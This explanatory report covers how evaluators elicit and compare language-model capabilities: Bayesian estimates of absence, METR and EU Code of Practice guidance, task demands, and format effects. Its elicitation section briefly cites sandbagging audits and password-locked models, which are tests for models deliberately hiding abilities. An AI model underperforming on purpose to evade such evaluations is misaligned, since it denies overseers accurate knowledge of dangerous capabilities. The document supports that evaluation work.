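| Initial probability that the ability is present | Chance of absence if r = 60% | Chance of absence if r = 95% |
|---|---|---|
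| 20% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 80% | 38% | 83% |

Suppose 100 of 200 models have an ability, and a search finds it in 60% of the models that have it. The search would fail on 40 models with the ability and all 100 without it, so a model on which it fails has a 71% chance (100 of 140) of lacking the ability. If the search found the ability in 95% of the models that have it, it would miss only five, and that chance would rise to 95% (100 of 105).

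The bottom row applies when a similar or slightly weaker model has already shown the ability. In that case, a failed search with r at 95% still leaves a 17% chance that the ability is present. That chance may be too high for deciding whether to release a dangerous model but acceptable for choosing software for routine work.

As with extra prompts, a second search helps only if it can find abilities that the first would miss. If two independent searches each have a 60% chance of finding an ability that exists, together they have an 84% chance. If both fail and the prior odds were even, there is an 86% chance that the ability is absent.

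Evaluators can estimate r by applying the whole procedure to models with planted abilities. If it finds 19 out of 20, the estimate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. If r were 75% and the ability was equally likely to be present or absent before the search, a failed search would raise the probability of absence to only 80%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten test models and one team of investigators, and states that this was too few to estimate detection rates. Planted abilities may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate of r too high.

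### What a claim of inability should report

Safety evaluators often need to show that a model can't do something dangerous, even with help from a skilled user, so their guidance focuses on elicitation effort. METR says a test score should represent what the model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement after training. Evaluators should give the model good tools and basic fine-tuning, then fix the main causes of failure on the development set. On the test set, they should read every run that fell short of the best possible result and describe why.

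METR also lists warning signs of poor elicitation. One is frequent failure on easy tasks, since success should usually fall smoothly from the easiest tasks to the hardest. Another is widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. Evaluators should test their procedure on a familiar model, and METR suggests a password-locked model as an additional check. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team would test this declaration by trying to improve the result.

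The declaration is useful because it can turn out to be wrong, but it depends on the evaluators' skill and imagination. METR acknowledges that evaluators who follow its guidelines can underestimate a model if some fixable limitations do not appear as distinct failures, and overestimate it if they mistake real failures for spurious ones. METR hopes a small, experienced team could complete the work within a month.

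The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers of general-purpose AI who sign it to some of these practices. They must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of missing an ability. They must at least match the elicitation skills of likely misusers, and test the model with tools like those it will have in use. Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, which may include activations, raw output scores and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. They must also have the resources to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind.

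Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless they have already assessed a similarly safe model or can't find anyone qualified. These requirements cover most stages of the search, but the Code's appendix on evaluations sets no minimum for r and does not require tests on planted abilities. A developer could therefore use every recommended method without knowing how often those methods reveal an ability the model has.

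The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies may comply with the law by other means. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

Developers' reports show parts of this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practices of eight developers with the Code in November 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cyber tests and the use of "pass@5" in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts would score 67%, so readers can't interpret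 the result unless the report states the number of attempts.

A careful result can also become outdated as elicitation improves. The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that any safety margin they calculate is large enough.

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack and reports that it solved none of 60 test tasks. The evaluators had chosen the prompts and tools on 40 other tasks. They read all 60 failures and found no bugs or refusals, and fine-tuning the model on expert solutions did not help. The same procedure had revealed 27 of 30 planted abilities of similar difficulty. If the ability was equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, and the procedure had a 90% chance of revealing it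 if present (r), the chance that it is absent would be about 91%. A score of zero out of 60 is also compatible with a success rate of almost 5% on each attempt, so the report should include tests with as many attempts as an attacker could make.

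## How to compare models of different sizes

The simplest way to compare two models is to give both the same prompt and see which scores higher. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested three models this way, using the framing that correctly describes an injection into the activations. Which model scored highest depended on whether the prompt included the document arguing for introspection. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

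| Model | No document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who tested without the document would conclude that Llama can detect injections and that a model half its size can't, but the smaller model leads by almost 32 points when given the document.

Llama's 37.9% is below chance, but its answers still contained some information about the injections, if less than without the document. Injections made Llama less likely to answer "yes", so reversing every answer would raise the score to 62.1%. Only someone who already knew which trials contained an injection could have known to reverse the answers, so 37.9% is still the right figure for how far to trust Llama's reports under this prompt.

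The table provides little evidence about the effect of size itself. The researchers set the injection strength to 20 for the smaller Qwen model, 10 for the larger one and 2.5 for Llama, and the same strength can disturb one model much more than another. The smaller Qwen model was also trained for programming, while the other two are general models.

Under the same framing, the larger Qwen model scored between 79% and 94% with any of the five documents, including the meaningless filler text, so it could score well without the document's argument. Its best result over all 24 prompts was at least 96.6%, compared with 84.0% for the smaller Qwen model. The two models scored almost equally poorly under the plain prompt, but the larger one did better when each had a prompt that suited it.

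### Task demands and small models

A prompt that suits one model and not another distorts any comparison between them. If the usual tests are systematically harder on small models for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, the comparison is biased against those models. Hu and Frank (2024) looked for such a bias in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They took the idea from developmental psychology, where young children often fail a complicated version of a task and pass a simpler one. If models are like children in this respect, a more demanding test should lower every model's score, with the largest drops for small models.

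One study tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. It measured each of four abilities with two methods, one more demanding than the other.

| Ability | Example | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
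| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the intuitive one |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Ask which word is most likely to come next | Measure the word's probability directly after the passage |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more correct, 1 or 2 | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

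The first two rows compare production with forced choice. The last two compare a metalinguistic question, which asks the model about language, with a direct measurement of probability.

For word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the effect of the demands as a difference in the log-probability of the right word. For the other abilities, they converted both accuracies to log-odds:

demand gap = log-odds(accuracy with lower demands) − log-odds(accuracy with higher demands)

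The gap tended to shrink as models grew, for all four abilities. The link between size and gap was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. Larger models didn't generally score higher on reflective reasoning, because they strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer, such as $3 for the coat when the right answer is $1.50. Among the Pythia models, however, the gap hardly changed with size in either reasoning test. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the others.

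They also tested ten checkpoints of a single model, OLMo 7B, from different points in its training. Analogical reasoning scores improved earlier with forced choice than with production. The probability of the right last word levelled off early when they measured it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the metalinguistic question. Size can't explain these differences, because the model had 7 billion parameters throughout.

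Guessing could account for part of the results on reasoning. Suppose a model fails in production when it doesn't know the answer, but guesses between two options in forced choice. If it knows 10% of the answers, it scores 10% in production and 55% in forced choice, a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. If it knows 60%, it scores 60% and 80%, a gap of 1.0. The gap shrinks as the model learns more, even though neither method places any extra demand on it. The two language tests avoid this problem because guessing gives 50% under both methods in the grammar test, and the word prediction test has no options to guess from. They are therefore better evidence that small models suffer more from task demands, though the grammar result is only just significant.

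It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Hu and Frank used a single wording for each metalinguistic question and tested only base models available by March 2024. Instruction-tuned models are trained extensively to answer questions about text, which may narrow the gap. Forced choice is also not always the easier method. Hu and Frank cite experiments in which models did better at writing an answer than at choosing one, possibly because the wrong options were designed to mislead.

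### One fact in six formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed individual facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. They tested 105 checkpoints on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats with ten wordings each. They counted a fact as known in a format when the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, was above 0.6. They counted a format as learned once the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in it.

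| Format | Training step at which the model had learned it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Picking the answer that is *not* correct | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | A later stage, which trains on long texts |

The checkpoints were about 14,000 steps apart, so the model could answer ordinary multiple choice questions just two checkpoints after it could complete sentences. It could not judge statements as true or false until more than a million steps later. A true/false test at step 100,000 would have missed many facts that the model could already supply at the end of a sentence.

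Learning a format did not make every known fact available in it. Elhelo and colleagues checked 1,031 combinations of fact and format in which the model had learned the format and knew the fact in another format. In 47.9% of them, the fact was not available in the learned format. A 32-billion-parameter model failed in 50.3%, so greater size did not solve the problem. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the larger model did better, failing in 33.5% of combinations compared with 49.2% for the smaller one, though there were fewer combinations. Some of these failures may be facts that were just above the threshold in one format and just below it in another.

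Success in some formats was also a better predictor of success in others. Facts that the model knew by completing sentences became available on time in other formats in 62% to 94% of cases. Facts that it knew from either kind of multiple choice did so in 3% to 42% of cases, excluding true/false judgements. Picking the right city from a list takes less knowledge than naming it. A large model may therefore be much better than a small one at producing the same facts, even if the two match on multiple choice.

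Hu and Frank treat a score as reflecting both a model's underlying ability and the demands of the test. Elhelo and colleagues found evidence that the two are less cleanly separated. They searched several models for small sets of components that supported one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% on the target fact and format, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. They designed the search to find such sets, so the result doesn't rule out shared storage of the same facts across formats, but it does show that a model can lose a fact in one format and keep it in another.

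The models depended less on any one set of components when they reasoned before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for the tested format lowered accuracy on questions about landmark locations by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Letting both models reason first is therefore one way to make a comparison depend less on the format, unless the test is meant to measure immediate answers.

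### Unequal preparation

Two models may also have been trained to different degrees on the kind of question in the test. Developers can include question-and-answer templates in the training text, or choose training text that improves benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the model to have seen the test questions, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

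They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, using this formula for accuracy:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the training computation, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at the chance level r until log C reaches c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

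The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, as expected if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

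Two further experiments support this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave those models an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the same models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning both groups reduced the advantage to 0.6 points on each test. The researchers also tested all 56 models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The newer models had no significant advantage in the cloze format, but with lettered options their advantage was about as large as on MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the test questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats, so practice at choosing letters explains the pattern better.

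One objection is that fine-tuning changes what the test measures. A model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned mathematics as well as the test format, so its new score is weak evidence of what it could do before. This is a serious problem for comparing how good two finished models are at mathematics today, but it matters less for choosing which model to train further. Differences between the models also remained after fine-tuning. Computation still separated strong models from weak ones, and the formula explained 98.9% of the variance on MMLU and 95.8% on GSM8K.

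The choice of training data is harder to defend. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, call equal fine-tuning before a test "train-before-test". They fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points. An evaluator could therefore unintentionally favour one model by picking a dataset that suits it.

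Wang and Heckel propose a two-stage reinforcement learning method that needs no separate training set. In the first stage, the model is trained on a single solved example, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers the test questions many times, without access to the answer key, and is rewarded when its final answer matches the most common one. Changing the solved example changed the MATH500 score by less than one point.

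After this training, the correlation between model results on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Differences between base models and versions fine-tuned for reasoning mostly disappeared. According to the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but almost none of that advantage remained. Llama-3.2-3B had scored 0.6% on MATH500 as a base model and 50.0% after fine-tuning, and with the new method the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. Part of this convergence may come from differences in test settings, because Wang and Heckel took the earlier scores from other papers and ran the later tests themselves. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead even with the new method.

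Training also raised small models' scores on MIMIC-CDM, a test of diagnosis from patient records. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 69.4% to 86%. An evaluator who tested these models only before training would have attributed much of their failure to a lack of medical knowledge.

Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can change its score without teaching it anything about medicine or mathematics. If the model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts and gives every wrong answer less often, the training can push its success rate on that question towards 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, the training can push the rate towards 0%. The final score is therefore closer to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right than to its ordinary success rate. The training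 can also fail completely, because a model that always gives the same answer always earns the reward. When Wang and Heckel skipped the solved example, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%.

Training on the test questions might also have overfitted the models to those questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on one half of MATH500 and testing on the other. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. The method doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs can look different, so agreement between programs is a poor sign of correctness.

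### Abilities said to appear only at scale

Researchers call an ability emergent if models below a certain size score at chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Task demands can produce this pattern even if the ability grows steadily. Suppose a scorer marks an answer correct only if the model knows it and writes it in the required format, and suppose the two are independent. The figures below are invented.

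| Parameters | Knows the answer | Follows the format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 7 billion | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 13 billion | 60% | 95% | 57% |

In this example, knowledge grows by ten points at every step in model size. The score makes it look as if the knowledge appears between 3 and 7 billion parameters because that is where the ability to follow the format appears.

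Hu and Frank conclude that the size at which an ability becomes visible depends partly on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that sudden jumps in scores between model sizes faded as they fine-tuned models on more of the test task, and that the scores of much smaller models then helped predict those of larger ones. Other researchers had attributed the jumps to the choice of metric, since all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that on MMLU, fine-tuning removes the jump but changing the metric does not.

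These results show that a model doesn't need to be large to acquire the ability, though the small models may have lacked it before fine-tuning. Anyone who claims that an ability requires scale has to rule out both that small models already have it but the test doesn't detect it, and that a modest amount of training would give it to them.

A jump in performance can matter in practice even when only the format causes it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) forecasts the point at which models begin to succeed with few-shot prompts. It estimates this point from the results of fine-tuning models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters at many stages of their training, on tasks including MMLU and GSM8K. A developer who plans to release a model without further training needs this estimate, because users will not see the ability until the model reaches that point.

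The introspection experiments could easily have led to a mistaken claim about scale. Lindsey's first results came from Anthropic's commercial models, and the most capable of them generally did best. Under the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost never reported an injection, which fit the view that only the most advanced models can detect them. With other prompts, it detected many. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that this kind of introspection isn't exclusive to frontier models. They tested no model below 32 billion parameters, so their experiments can't show how small a model could be and still have this ability.

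### Four ways to compare two scores

Even when a test is sound, evaluators have to decide which of each model's scores to compare, for example when a small and a large model take the same test under four prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 45% | 70% | 30% |
| Large model | 60% | 65% | 68% | 62% |

Here are four possible rules, with the question that each one answers.

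| Rule | Small | Large | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, fixed in advance (A) | 20% | 60% | Which model does better with exactly this prompt? |
| Mean | 41% | 64% | Which does better if users write all four prompts equally often? |
| Worst prompt for each | 20% | 60% | Which does better if nobody can control the wording? |
| Best prompt for each | 70% | 68% | Which can do more with a prompt chosen to suit it? |

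Only the last rule favours the small model. The same-prompt rule would favour it too if the evaluator had fixed prompt C, so anyone who uses that rule should explain their choice of prompt. The large model leads by 40 points with prompt A but trails by two when each model gets its best prompt. Reporting both differences lets readers see that most of the large model's advantage comes from performing better with poor prompts. That advantage matters to a company whose customers write their own prompts, but much less to one that can write a single good prompt and use it for every request.

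The best-prompt rule comes closest to measuring a capability gap, the difference that remains after proper elicitation of both models, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. If each score comes from 100 questions and the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the two-point difference is about 6.5 points, so it is uncertain which model is better with its best prompt. The best of several scores is also partly luck, so the evaluator should choose the prompts on one set of questions and compare the models on another. In this example, luck probably affects the large model more. Chance could explain the differences among its four scores, so its best prompt may well score closer to its mean of 64% on new questions. The small model's 70% is 25 points above its next-best score, a gap too large for luck to explain.

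The evaluator has to search for prompts equally thoroughly for both models, because an uneven search can change which one scores higher. If the evaluator tries only A and B on the small model and all four prompts on the large one, the small model scores 45% and the large one 68%. If the evaluator tries all four on the small model and only A on the large one, the small model scores 70% and the large one 60%.

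Testing two models with the same list of prompts doesn't guarantee equal effort, because someone may have developed the list on one of them. Sclar and colleagues found that formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. It is better to use the same search procedure for each model, even if it selects different prompts. For instance, evaluators could allow 20 prompts and two days of work per model, choose prompts using 500 questions and report results on 500 others. They should give both models the same access to worked examples, tools and fine-tuning. They should also check whether small changes to the chosen prompts reverse the result, because in Brittlebench a single edit often changed the ranking of the open models.

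Equal effort can also mean equal cost. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, a user can run it ten times for the price of one attempt by the large model. With prompt A, the small model has a 20% success rate, so ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of solving a question at least once, compared with 60% for a single attempt by the large model. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a correct answer. The 89% figure also assumes that the small model has the same 20% chance on every question. If it always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, its success rate after ten attempts is still 20%.

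Choosing a harness raises the same difficulty as choosing a prompt. Suppose evaluators test how well models play unfamiliar computer games. A large model scores 60% with the standard harness that the evaluators use for every model, and 95% with a harness that its own developer designed to manage the context (the text available to the model as it works).

The first figure follows the same-prompt rule. The second is closer to the best-prompt rule, but comparing it with another model's score is fair only if that model also ran with features designed for it. Which figure better estimates the model's ability depends on what the test is for. If keeping track of a long series of actions is part of the ability being tested, the developer's harness may do some of that tracking for the model. If the test is about working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, keeping track of actions is a task demand,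 and 60% understates what the model can do.
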